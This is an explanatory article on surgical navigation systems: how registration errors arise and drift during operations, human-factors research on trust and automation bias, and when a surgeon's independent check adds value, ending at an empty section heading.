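# How trust in machine spatial guidance weakens expert checking

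## How a navigation system locates an instrument, and how the location goes wrong

Spatial guidance is machine output about where an instrument, vehicle or target is, or where to go or look. Pilots and ship's officers steer by it, radiologists get it as marks on an image, and surgeons use it to find their way inside the body. In each job, the skilled person using the system is also its overseer, responsible for noticing when it is wrong. Surgical navigation is a good place to start because an error of two or three millimetres can matter and the surgeon often cannot see the target directly.

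A surgeon clearing a diseased sinus through the nostril can see the tissue in front of the instrument through an endoscope, but the eye socket and the base of the skull are hidden behind thin bone. A monitor shows slices of the patient's CT scan, with a crosshair marking where the software calculates the instrument's tip to be. A spine surgeon driving a screw through a small incision watches much the same display. In both operations, the scan may be hours or days old.

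*Image-Guided Surgery* (Siewerdsen, 2025), a review of the technology, distinguishes navigation from imaging that shows the anatomy and the instrument together, such as live X-ray, ultrasound or endoscopic video. With such imaging, the surgeon sees where the tool lies relative to the tissue, whereas navigation software infers it.

Surgeons have decent reasons to rely on the inference. *Image-Guided Navigation in Spine Surgery* (Wilson, Fontenot and colleagues, 2024) describes a meta-analysis of 37,337 pedicle screws, which run through the narrow bridge of bone at the back of a vertebra. Median accuracy was 95.2% with navigation based on three-dimensional X-ray imaging and 90.3% without it. The advantage is less clear in the neck, probably partly because the neck is the most mobile part of the spine. *Impact of a novel spine stabilization technique on intervertebral movement* (Friedlander,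 Külling and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 14,000 neck screws in which surgeons placed 83% accurately with navigation and 85% freehand.

### From scan to screen

Navigation starts with a scan, usually CT or MRI, that gives every point of the anatomy three coordinates. The team may use a scan from an earlier appointment or take one with the patient on the operating table.

Next, the system tracks the instrument. An optical tracker uses a stereo infrared camera to locate reflective or light-emitting markers on the tool. An electromagnetic tracker surrounds the patient with a varying field and infers the position of small coils in the tool from the current the field induces in them. The optical camera has no view of a tip buried in the body, so the software calculates the tip's position from the markers and the tool's known shape, which adds another error. *CT-Navigated Spinal Instrumentations*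 (2022) gives a manufacturer's bench-test figure of up to 2.3 mm for incorrect registration of the tool.

The team fixes a second set of markers, called the reference marker, rigidly to the patient, for example on the head frame, on a pin in the pelvis, or on a spinous process (one of the bony ridges down the middle of the back). The system measures the tool's position relative to this marker. If the patient shifts on the table, the reference marker shifts too, so the display stays correct.

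The tracker and the scan still use different coordinates. Registration is the computed alignment between the medical image and the patient's body. In its simplest form the surgeon touches a tracked pointer to points that also show up on the scan, such as stickers, bone screws, or landmarks like the corner of the eye. Three points that do not lie on one line are the minimum. The software then searches for the single rotation and shift, T, that brings the touched points p as close as possible to their partners q on the scan, by minimising

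$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert q_j - T(p_j)\rVert^2$$

Other methods match a laser sweep of the face to the skin surface on the scan, or track the scanner while it takes an image in the operating room. In 2D/3D registration, the software aligns a flat X-ray taken during surgery with a three-dimensional scan.

From then on, the software applies T to each new tool position and draws the result without testing T again. The crosshair therefore looks just as sharp and moves just as smoothly when the registration is bad as when it is good.

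### The error on the screen and the error at the target

Engineers distinguish three quantities, which MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, a set of course notes, defines as follows.

- **Fiducial localization error (FLE)** is the distance between a marker's true position and the position that the system records for it. ("Fiducial" is the engineers' word for a marker used in alignment.) Skin slides, pointers slip and scans have limited resolution. Nobody knows the FLE for a particular patient; engineers estimate it from repeated measurements.
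- **Fiducial registration error (FRE)** is the mismatch left over at the markers after the software has found its best fit. The system can calculate this, and many systems display it.
- **Target registration error (TRE)** is the distance between where the system places the point of interest and where that point really is. This is the error that can hurt the patient. For a target deep in the body the system cannot measure it, because it would need to know the true position already.

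Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, worked out how large the TRE should be on average. With N markers, the two errors relate to FLE like this (each square is an average over many registrations):

$$\mathrm{FRE}^2 \approx \left(1-\frac{2}{N}\right)\mathrm{FLE}^2$$

$$\mathrm{TRE}^2 \approx \frac{\mathrm{FLE}^2}{N}\left[1+\frac{(d_1/f_1)^2+(d_2/f_2)^2+(d_3/f_3)^2}{3}\right]$$

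For each of three perpendicular axes through the middle of the marker set, d is the target's distance from the axis, and f is the markers' root-mean-square distance from it.

The formula for FRE includes the number of markers and how accurately they were located, but not the position of the target. The formula for TRE has two parts. FLE²/N is the error at the centre of the markers, where random errors in locating them partly cancel. The sum is the error caused by a slight rotation in the fit. This error is small near the markers and grows with distance from them, just as a small error of aim matters more at long range.

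If the surgeon uses four markers and the FLE is 1 mm, the expected FRE is √(1 − 2/4), or 0.71 mm, wherever the target lies. If the target is about as far from each axis as the markers are (d = f), the TRE is √(¼ × 2), which is also 0.71 mm. If the surgeon instead bunches the markers together, so that the target is four times as far from each axis as they are (d = 4f), the TRE is √(¼ × 17), or 2.06 mm. The error at the target has nearly tripled, but the expected FRE shown on the screen is still 0.71 mm.

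| Markers | Position of target | Expected FRE | Expected TRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | d = f | 0.71 mm | 0.71 mm |
| 4 | d = 4f | 0.71 mm | 2.06 mm |
| 10 | d = f | 0.89 mm | 0.45 mm |

In the last row, increasing the number of markers from four to ten improves the guidance, even though the displayed figure gets worse.

Even with the usual markers in the usual places, a lower FRE than usual does not indicate a more accurate registration for today's patient. Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, proved to a first approximation that, for a given system with normally distributed marker errors, any measure of how well the markers fit is statistically independent of the TRE. Computer simulations of the exact problem agreed. He advised surgeons to stop using such measures to judge an individual patient's registration. The earlier paper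 had already found that accuracy is generally worst near the markers that line up best. A marker far from the others strongly influences the fit, so it pulls the alignment towards its own recorded position, including any error in that position.

The proof assumes random, independent errors. A gross blunder, such as touching the wrong marker, does not fit that assumption and will often produce a large FRE. A high FRE is therefore a reason to register again, but a low FRE does not justify checking less carefully.

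Measurements confirm the effect of distance. Taleb, Guigou and colleagues (2023), in *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck*, describe a test in which registration with a template on the upper jaw gave a TRE of 1.5 mm at the front of the skull and 3.26 mm at the side. They also compare results for the same systems on plastic heads or cadavers and on patients. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.19 mm for one system and from 0.8 to 1.97 mm for another, so laboratory results overstate accuracy in the operating room. They put the limit of acceptable error at 2 mm for needle and electrode procedures in the brain and at 0.5 mm for cochlear implants.

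Registration can also be off by an entire vertebra. *Automatic image registration on intraoperative CBCT compared to Surface Matching registration* (2024) reports five cases in which surface matching aligned a vertebra with its neighbour on the scan. Adjacent vertebrae look alike, particularly in the chest, so the surfaces may fit fairly well at the wrong level. The surgeons in that study had long experience with navigation.

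### How accuracy decays during the operation

After registration, the display depends for hours on the assumptions that the reference marker stays put relative to the patient and that the anatomy keeps the shape it had on the scan. Siewerdsen notes that surgical navigation systems still treat the patient and the image as rigidly linked.

The first assumption can fail if an elbow or a drape moves the reference marker. Tilting the marker by one degree shifts the computed position of a point 10 cm away by about 1.7 mm. Hu, Li and Cao (2026), in *System-Level Error Propagation and Tail-Risk Amplification in Reference-Based Robotic Navigation*, found a similar sensitivity in a robot guided by X-rays from two directions, where the reference structure sits on the robot. In their simulations, rotating that structure by up to two degrees greatly increased both the average error and the worst errors,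 while sliding it a comparable amount made little difference. They warn that average accuracy hides the bad cases, which an overseer is there to catch.

*The silent loss of neuronavigation accuracy* (Stieglitz, Fichtner and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known measurements from real operations. It reviews 55 consecutive head operations in which the team had rechecked the error at fixed points on the head holder and the bone. Just after registration, the error averaged 2.9 mm at the nasion, the notch between forehead and nose. Putting on the surgical drapes added 2.7 mm, attaching skin retractors 1.2 mm and opening the skull 1.0 mm. Over time, the loss of accuracy was 1.3 mm after half an hour and 4.4 mm after five and a half hours. The losses by step and by time overlap, so they should not be added together. The loss is silent because the camera still has a clear view of the reference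 marker, and any FRE on the screen dates from before the drapes went on.

Those checks used bone and metal, but the brain moves once the surgeon opens the dura, the membrane around it, and fluid drains away. *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma* (2026), a review of tumour surgery, reports average shifts of 4.6 mm at the brain's surface and 5.1 mm at the deep edge of the tumour. In one series, surface structures moved by as much as 24 mm, and the deep edge moved more than 3 mm in 66% of cases. Re-registering to the skull does not correct for this because the skull has not moved, so the surgeon needs a new image or a model of the deformation.

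Each vertebra is rigid, but vertebrae move relative to one another, and the reference marker usually sits on only one of them. In *Intraoperative Error Propagation in 3-Dimensional Spinal Navigation From Nonsegmental Registration*, Guha, Jakubovic and colleagues (2019) found that, in four cadavers, navigation error in the neck and lower back grew by 2 mm or more once the tool was two or more levels from the marker. Surgical manipulation displaced vertebrae by 1.55 mm on average, and by at least 2 mm at 38.5% of the levels in the lower back. In ten living patients, breathing alone moved vertebrae by an average of 1.96 mm. The researchers recommend working within two levels of the marker.

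Friedlander and colleagues isolated the effect of pressure. A robot pushed on each neck vertebra of a cadaver with a force of 30 newtons, roughly the weight of 3 kg, to imitate placing a screw. In one test the pushed vertebra moved 2.8 mm and its neighbour, which carried the registration, moved 2.0 mm. The navigation picture follows the neighbour, so the screen would miss 0.8 mm of the movement. The missed movement averaged 0.6 mm when the registered vertebra was one level away, 1.2 mm at two levels and 1.5 mm at three. When a second robotic arm held the pushed vertebra still, these errors fell to 0.38, 0.69 and 1.04 mm. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a single specimen with two naturally fused vertebrae, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the robot. But the surgeon's own push creates the error, and much of it may vanish when the push ends, so anyone checking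 with the tool at rest could miss it.

### What the surgeon has besides the screen

The quickest way to test the alignment is to put the pointer on a recognisable point and see whether the crosshair lands on the same point in the scan. Surgeons can use natural landmarks or make their own. *CT-Navigated Spinal Instrumentations* reports the use of reference screws, which let surgeons test the alignment before each new implant. For brain surgery, *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* (2022) describes small holes drilled in the bone around the opening, and suggests using prominent blood vessels on the brain's surface as landmarks once the dura is open.

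Passing a landmark test is evidence of accuracy at that landmark, but under the TRE formula the error can be much larger at a target further from the markers. If the reference marker slips before the surgeon records the drilled holes, the holes cannot correct for the slip, because their recorded positions already include the misalignment.

Surgeons can also check the location against the anatomy they see and the feel of the tissue. If a surgeon expects firm bone and meets something soft, that is evidence independent of the tracker. This check takes no extra time, but the quality of the evidence varies. Taleb and colleagues observe that sight and touch become vaguer when an operation runs longer than expected, which is also when Stieglitz's team found the largest drift.

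A fresh X-ray or CT scan is the strongest evidence of an instrument's location, because it shows the instrument and the bone in one picture. *Computed Tomography-Based Navigation System in Current Spine Surgery* (2022) warns that faulty registration can go unnoticed and lead to a misplaced implant, and that even a scan taken during the operation is not a live picture. It advises surgeons to consider live X-ray when correcting the shape of the spine, because the navigation display cannot follow that movement. Scanning also takes time and adds radiation. In *Minimally Invasive, CT Neuronavigated Posterolateral Pedicle Screw Placement in Upper Cervical Spine* (2026), the surgeons took a median of three scans per case and described the total dose as non-trivial. Surgeons cannot scan before every hand movement, so for most of the operation they rely on the crosshair and on what they can see and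 feel.

### What machine learning adds

Machine learning is now used at several points in this chain. Researchers have trained neural networks to do the registration itself, including accounting for the bending of soft tissue, which rigid methods ignore. According to Siewerdsen, most of that work was still in the laboratory as of 2025. Products have moved faster in building and labelling models of the anatomy. In July 2026 the FDA (2026), the US regulator, placed Smith+Nephew's TESSA system in the category of navigation instruments for use inside joints. Eydis (2026) reports in *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* that the software builds a three-dimensional model of the patient's joint from an MRI or CT scan and lays it over the live video from inside the joint. Graphics drawn over the real or video view are called an overlay. In knee ligament surgery, the overlay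 helps the surgeon place the tunnel in the thigh bone that will hold the new ligament.

Surgeons in London used a different kind of system in May 2026 to remove a pituitary tumour through the nose. The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* gives the tumour's size as 11 mm and reports the hospital trust's statement that the operation was a world first. According to Landymore (2026), in *Doctors Just Used AI to Perform Brain Surgery*, the software analysed the endoscope's video, tracked the instruments, marked where hidden nerves and vessels were most likely to be, and highlighted areas that were safe to work in. Its developers had trained it on hundreds of videos of similar operations in which people had outlined the vessels and nerves by hand. The surgeons stayed in control throughout. A mistake by such a system would be a misplaced or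 missing outline, which FRE does not measure.

Software is also changing the fresh images that surgeons might order to check the navigation. *FDA clears CT-free 3D imaging software for spine, orthopedic surgery* (Eydis, 2026) reports the clearance of 3D-Anywhere, a Provect AI program that turns ordinary X-rays from a mobile machine into CT-like three-dimensional images during the operation. This gives hospitals without a scanner in the operating room a view they did not have before. However, a surgeon who uses that view to test the navigation is comparing one computed picture with another, and needs to know how both can fail.

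## What independent checking means, and when following the machine is a mistake

Too much trust in the machine is only one reason a surgeon might follow a crosshair that is 5 mm off, though it is the one people tend to assume. The surgeon might also distrust the display but have nothing better to go on, glance at the tissue without taking it in, or notice something odd and put it down to the patient's anatomy. A warning against too much trust would help in few of these cases. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have separate words for most of these failures, although they do not all use the words in the same way.

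### Trust, reliance and attention

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, the overseer's expectation that the machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. The paper borrows a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step, as when an operator trusts a system but has no time to switch it on. In surgery the opposite is probably more common. A surgeon who doubts the registration relies on it anyway because the target is hidden and another scan is costly.

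People's trust in an aid can also recover without their checking it less. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. One group saw the aid fail at the start. Their trust ratings fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking never slackened. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in a group that had seen no early failure.

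Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call too much trust "overtrust" and too little "distrust". They also describe two finer properties that matter a good deal for navigation. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how far it attaches to particular parts or functions of the system. A surgeon may know that navigation is accurate to 2 mm on average and still trust it equally at the front and the side of the skull, or equally before and after the drapes go on. That trust is correct on average but doesn't help the surgeon decide when to check.

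Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and automation*, distinguish misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, from disuse, which is failing to use one that would have helped. Lee and See's example of disuse is a paper mill whose operators rejected its automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Calibrated reliance means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

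Complacency is checking a system less often than the risk warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An operation fits that description fairly well. The definition needs a standard for how much checking the risk warrants, which researchers have often left out. Without one, calling an operator complacent means only that they missed something. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes a standard for a flight simulator by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In that model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, and participants with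 constant, highly reliable automation used a pattern with a higher penalty.

Automation bias covers two kinds of error. An overseer makes an omission error by missing an event because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error by acting on wrong machine advice despite contrary evidence. Policy writers often use the term more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for instance, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which covers nearly everything in this section. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defines it more narrowly and divides it into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, the user follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that was easy to get. In the strong form, the user knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. If no contrary evidence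 was available, the paper does not count the error as automation bias.

Two further terms concern attention alone. Attentional tunnelling is focusing on one display or task for longer than is safe, at the expense of other sources. Inattentional blindness is failing to notice a visible but unexpected thing because attention is elsewhere, even when looking straight at it. A surgeon absorbed in an overlay may experience both at once, but moving the missed information closer to the overlay might cure the tunnelling without reducing the blindness.

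Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. In one account, which Jovchevski and colleagues trace to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, people use the machine's output as a shortcut to save mental effort. In the other, they think too highly of the machine. Skitka's results suggest that both accounts are right under different conditions. When all the contrary data were easy to see, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted who would comply with it. When the data took work to find, vigilance and effort mattered far more. A possible explanation is that effort determines whether people look for contrary data, while belief in the machine affects how they interpret what they find.

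### Five steps to a caught error

For someone to correct an error, all five of the following have to happen.

| Step | How a surgeon can fail at it | Usual name for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence exists | Nothing the surgeon can see or feel distinguishes the right spot from one 5 mm away | None, since the surgeon has made no mistake |
| The overseer looks at it | The surgeon skips the landmark test, or watches the screen and neglects the endoscope | Complacency, attentional tunnelling, weak automation bias |
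| The overseer sees a mismatch | The surgeon's eyes pass over the tissue without taking it in, or the difference is too small to notice | Inattentional blindness, in the first case |
| The overseer blames the machine | The surgeon takes the discrepancy for odd anatomy, or for a lapse of their own | Strong automation bias |
| The overseer acts | The surgeon believes the display is off and carries on regardless | No settled name |

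An observer sees the surgeon follow a wrong crosshair whichever of these steps fails. Manzey and colleagues found a way to distinguish some of these failures. Participants had to click on a reading to see it, and it stayed visible for ten seconds, so the log recorded which readings each person had opened. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected it, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been.

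Of 88 participants, 11 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much too low. Only one participant knew of all the contrary evidence and still followed the aid, and could not give a clear reason. Similarly, in an earlier experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong advice had checked everything. People who caught the error had spent longer than usual on the readings that did not fit, but those who missed it had not.

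The numbers are small, and the participants were engineering students using a simulator, not surgeons. Still, a rule requiring everyone to open every reading would not have helped five of the 11.

Surgeons' own accounts are more reassuring. For *Automation in Surgery* (2009), Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues surveyed 213 German surgeons who used navigation. All but 3% said they checked the system before a particularly critical step, but about 20% did not check it repeatedly during long operations. Fifteen surgeons (7%) said they would follow the system if it conflicted with their own assessment. Most were confident that they would quickly notice a malfunction, and only ten expressed doubts. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the silent drift that Stieglitz's team measured.

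Blaming the machine is perhaps the least obvious step, because people can notice a discrepancy without knowing its cause. Kahn and colleagues give an example from outside surgery. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement because of a faulty accounting system. Anyone could see the shortfalls in the accounts, but managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was wrong. A surgeon whose probe meets soft tissue where the screen shows bone faces the same kind of choice on a smaller scale. The bone may be diseased, the surgeon's hand may have slipped, or the registration may be wrong.

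The last step depends largely on the hospital. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that intervening requires enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. They warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. A trainee who doubts the crosshair when the senior surgeon is satisfied with it is in roughly that position, as is a surgeon who wants a fresh scan in a hospital with no scanner in the operating room.

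### What a weak step costs

The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the overseer detects and acts on. It is the product of the success rates at the five steps, where each rate counts only the errors for which every earlier step succeeded. The figures in the rest of this section are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose a surgeon succeeds at each of the five steps 93% of the time. The surgeon then catches 0.93⁵, or 70%, of the machine's errors. If the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, 0.6% of cases end with an uncaught error. Now suppose that after years of good results the surgeon has learned to assume that discrepancies are their own mistakes, and blames the machine only 27% of the time. If the other four steps are unchanged, the catch rate drops to 20%, and 1.6% of cases end with an uncaught error.

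A remedy can therefore work as intended and achieve almost nothing. If the hospital made this surgeon look at the contrary evidence every time, the catch rate would rise only from 20% to 22%. A more accurate machine might not make up for weaker checking either. If the manufacturer cut the error rate from 2% to 1%, but the surgeon's catch rate fell from 70% to 20% because the machine was so dependable, uncaught errors would rise from 0.6% to 0.8% of cases.

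Judging an overseer requires both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. A surgeon who rejected every reading would catch every error but would also discard every correct reading. If a machine is right 98% of the time, an overseer with a false-alarm rate of only 5% rejects good guidance in about 4.9% of cases, while the machine errs in 2%. Gaube and colleagues treat detecting errors as a less demanding goal than what they call synergy, where the overseer overrides bad outputs, accepts good ones, and may do better than either the person or the machine alone.

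### When a second opinion is independent

An independent check is a judgement of location formed from evidence that the system's output has not shaped. Statistics allows a stricter version. Let T be the true location, M the location the machine shows and H the overseer's own judgement. The judgement is independent if

$$P(H \mid T, M) = P(H \mid T)$$

A surgeon judges the tip's position independently of the screen if someone who knows the true position could not predict the surgeon's judgement any better by also seeing the screen. An experimenter could test this by moving the crosshair 5 mm to one side, leaving the tissue unchanged, and asking the surgeon again where the tip is. If the surgeon's answers shift with the crosshair, the judgement was not independent.

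The obvious way to lose independence is to look at the screen first. If a surgeon sees the crosshair on the edge of the eye socket and then feels for that edge, the check is probably weaker than if the surgeon had decided where the tip was before looking up, because the surgeon already knows what answer to expect.

A surgeon's check can also lack independence even if the surgeon never looks at the screen. If the surgeon learned the tumour's position from a scan taken that morning, and the brain has sagged since, the surgeon and the navigation system will both be wrong in the same direction. Their agreement shows only that they used the same scan. Comparing the three slices on a navigation display with one another isn't an independent check either, because the software draws all of them from a single registration.

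A check needs some accuracy and some independence from the machine. A blindfolded guess is fully independent, but it is worthless as a check because it is not informed by what is there. An overseer who always agrees with a machine that is right 98% of the time will also be right 98% of the time, but will catch none of the machine's errors.

### The argument for deferring

It is odd to ask a person to check a machine that hospitals bought because it is better than the person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls it ironic that the people whose imperfections the system should overcome end up overseeing it. If the machine really is better, it may seem that the overseer should defer to it. The argument for deferring is stronger than critics of automation bias sometimes allow.

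1. In cases of this kind, the machine locates the target more accurately than the overseer does.
2. When the two disagree, the overseer has no reliable sign of which of them is wrong this time.
3. So whenever the overseer overrides the machine, the machine was probably closer to the truth.
4. The overseer's job is to get the location right as often as possible.
5. So the overseer should follow the machine whenever they disagree.

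In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls this the track-record argument. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski developed it for human authorities, such as a doctor advising a patient. In its strong form, the argument holds that listeners should replace their own reasons with the authority's verdict rather than compromise between the two, because mixing in a less reliable opinion tends to make the result worse.

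Flying in cloud is the standard example of a situation where deferring to instruments saves lives. With no horizon in view, pilots feel their orientation partly through the inner ear, which responds to changes in rotation and soon stops responding to a steady turn. After a minute or so in a gentle bank, a pilot may feel level. When the pilot then levels the wings, it feels like a turn in the opposite direction, and the pilot is tempted to bank back into the original one. Pilots who gave in to that feeling have spiralled working aircraft into the ground. Flight instructors therefore teach students to trust the instruments over their bodily sensations, however strong.

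This pilot has contrary evidence, knows about it, and follows the machine anyway. Apart from the outcome, this fits Jovchevski and colleagues' description of strong automation bias. Whether deferring is a mistake therefore depends on how good the overseer's evidence against the machine was, not just on whether it existed, and on how well the habit of deferring works over many cases. In laboratory studies of automation bias, the contrary evidence is usually decisive, so following the machine is wrong. Outside the laboratory, that evidence is often unreliable, like the signals from the pilot's inner ear.

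Statisticians have a standard way of combining two unbiased, independent estimates, which is to weight each by the inverse of its variance (the square of its spread). If m and h are the machine's and the human's estimates of position along some line, and σ is the standard deviation of each, the best combined estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{m/\sigma_m^2 + h/\sigma_h^2}{1/\sigma_m^2 + 1/\sigma_h^2}$$

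If the machine's estimates have a spread of 1 mm and the surgeon's, made by eye and touch, have a spread of 4 mm, the best way to combine them gives the machine 16/17 of the weight, or 94%, and the surgeon 6%. The combined estimate has a spread of 0.97 mm, which is 3% better than the machine alone. A surgeon who simply followed the crosshair would do almost as well.

### The objection from hidden errors

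All of this assumes that the machine's errors have a spread of 1 mm. This is usually true of a navigation system, but a knocked reference marker can cause a much larger error. Suppose the hidden error is 8 mm. With 94% of the weight on the machine, the surgeon's correct opinion reduces the error in the combined estimate by only half a millimetre, to 7.5 mm.

An 8 mm disagreement between the surgeon and the machine is only weak evidence that the registration is wrong. The surgeon's own judgement is so rough that the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √(1² + 4²), or 4.1 mm, even when the registration is good. A gap of 8 mm is about 1.9 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a gap at least that large occurs by chance in about 5% of good registrations.

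Suppose the surgeon stops whenever the two estimates differ by 8 mm or more. This rule catches about half of all 8 mm errors. If one registration in 500 has such an error and the rest are sound, the surgeon will also stop unnecessarily about 52 times for each error caught. Understandably, few people would keep to the rule for long.

With better evidence, the surgeon's opinion goes from nearly useless to very good as an alarm. If the surgeon can cut their own spread from 4 mm to 2 mm, perhaps by touching a sharp bony edge close to the target, an 8 mm gap becomes 3.6 standard deviations. The same stopping rule then produces about one needless stop for every three errors caught, even though the surgeon's opinion still gets only 20% of the weight in the average.

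Losing independence weakens the check. Suppose that seeing the crosshair pulls the judgement of the surgeon with a 4 mm spread halfway towards it. An 8 mm error then produces a typical gap of only 4 mm, and the stopping rule catches about 16% of such errors instead of half. The false-alarm rate barely changes, so the surgeon would have no way of noticing that the check now misses most of these errors.

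The argument for deferring is therefore weakest where it assumes that the overseer never has a sign of whether the machine or the overseer is wrong. Lange rejects replacing the overseer's reasons with the machine's output, partly because a machine shows none of the usual signs of a shaky judgement, such as hesitation or self-doubt. People may also assume that such a successful system has already taken into account whatever they know. Lange thinks the output should count as one strong reason among others. On his view, users should defer by default but hold back when the case lies outside the domain in which the machine has proved itself, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they have evidence that the machine plausibly did not take into account.

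These conditions fit navigation rather well. A target far from the markers, or a brain that has shifted since the scan, is outside the proven domain. A crosshair that misses a known landmark is evidence of error, and a fresh X-ray is a comparably reliable source. Soft tissue where the screen shows bone is evidence the tracker could not have used. A vague feeling that the tip ought to be deeper does not meet these conditions, especially if it comes from studying the same scan. In the averaging example, it makes almost no difference whether the surgeon's estimate gets 6% of the weight or none. But a surgeon who stops forming an estimate has nothing to compare with the crosshair.

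Instrument flying also relies on independent checking. Instructors teach pilots to keep comparing several instruments rather than believe one. In many light aircraft, a vacuum pump drives the artificial horizon and electricity drives the turn indicator, so a single fault is unlikely to affect both. If the artificial horizon shows level wings while the turn indicator and the compass show a turn, the pilot has good reason to suspect the artificial horizon. Pilots overrule the inner ear, which is known to be unreliable in cloud, but they can still check one instrument against the others. A surgeon with a single navigation display has no second instrument and has to check the display by sight and touch.

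### Why skipping the check looks rational

Even a good check may not seem worth the trouble. Suppose the navigation is seriously wrong in one case in 500 and a check catches 80% of those errors. Averting one error would then take an average of 625 checks (500/0.8). A surgeon who navigates 100 operations a year and checks once in each would avert an error about every six years. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, those 625 checks would also lead to about 31 needless attempts to re-register or rescan.

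By this calculation, checking is worthwhile if the harm from one error is more than 625 times the burden of one check, including false alarms. At two minutes each, 625 checks take about 21 hours. Most surgeons would probably consider 21 hours well spent if it kept a screw out of someone's spinal canal. But they decide one check at a time, and each two-minute check nearly always shows that the crosshair was fine.

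Someone who skips a check is not necessarily lazy or overawed by the machine. Skipping it is sensible for a driver using a satnav, who will soon notice a wrong street and turn round, so an early check would save little. But a surgeon who drills into the wrong place cannot undo the damage. When harm is irreversible, checking beforehand may be the only chance to catch the error, and catching it prevents all of that harm rather than just a detour.

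The figure of one in 500 is also an average, and errors cluster in certain operations. Suppose a tenth of operations, say the long ones and those with a target far from the markers, contain nine tenths of the errors. Averting one error would then take about 69 checks in those operations and more than 5,600 in the rest. A surgeon who reasons from the overall average will check too little in the dangerous cases and perhaps too much in the safe ones. One bad registration can also misplace every screw the surgeon puts in with it. A software fault may affect one patient after another, so catching it once can protect many people the calculation doesn't count.

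Relying on the average also requires knowing it, which is difficult because uncaught errors are either not counted or counted much later as complications with no clear cause. A surgeon who stops checking because errors are rare loses the best way to find out that they have become more common.

Finally, the patient bears the risk when the surgeon skips the check to save two minutes. The hospital also benefits if the operating list finishes on time. A decision that looks rational to the surgeon can therefore be a bad one when everyone affected is considered, and the patient, who is under anaesthetic, cannot object. Most patients, if asked beforehand, would presumably want the surgeon to spend the two minutes.

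## Whether an overseer can see a misalignment at all

A surgeon who spends the two minutes may still miss the error, because it is too small to see or because the wrong alignment looks much like the right one. Trust doesn't cause this kind of miss, since someone who distrusted the system completely would see the same thing on the screen. A group at Johns Hopkins University has studied the problem for 2D/3D registration, the alignment of a flat X-ray with a CT scan.

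### Judging an outline on an X-ray

The software starts by guessing where the patient's bones were at the moment of the X-ray. The guess, θ, consists of six numbers, three for shifts and three for rotations. From the CT scan V, the software computes the X-ray that bones in that position would produce, P(V, θ), and measures how similar this simulated picture is to the real X-ray, I. It then adjusts the guess until it finds the position with the highest similarity, S:

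$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; S\big(I,\, P(V,\theta)\big)$$

The program draws the outline of the simulated bones over the real X-ray so that an overseer can check the result. If the registration is good, the outline follows the edges of the real bones. The overseer looks for places where it departs from those edges, then accepts or rejects the registration.

Seeing a misalignment is harder than it sounds. The software searches for the position in which the two pictures look most alike, so any wrong position it settles on probably looks fairly right.

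Errors in depth are a particular problem because, as *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration* points out, a flat X-ray carries no explicit information about depth. Suppose the edge of a bone lies x to the side of the beam's centre and z from the X-ray source. If the registration misplaces the bone slightly along the beam, the outline moves only x/z times as far as it would for the same error sideways. With plausible values of 50 mm for x and 700 mm for z, that is one fourteenth, so a 5 mm error in depth moves the outline only as far as a 0.36 mm error sideways.

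Even an error of several centimetres can be hard to see if it puts the outline neatly around the wrong vertebra. The same paper reports that nearly half of spinal neurosurgeons say they have operated on the wrong vertebra, and attributes these errors to the difficulty of telling vertebrae apart on X-ray.

The overseer also has to decide how much error is too much. *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do et al., 2025) accepted registrations with an average error below 2 mm. It also noted that the accuracy needed in spine procedures ranges from 0.0 to 3.8 mm, so an outline that is visibly 1 mm off could be fine for one screw and dangerous for another.

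### The Johns Hopkins experiments

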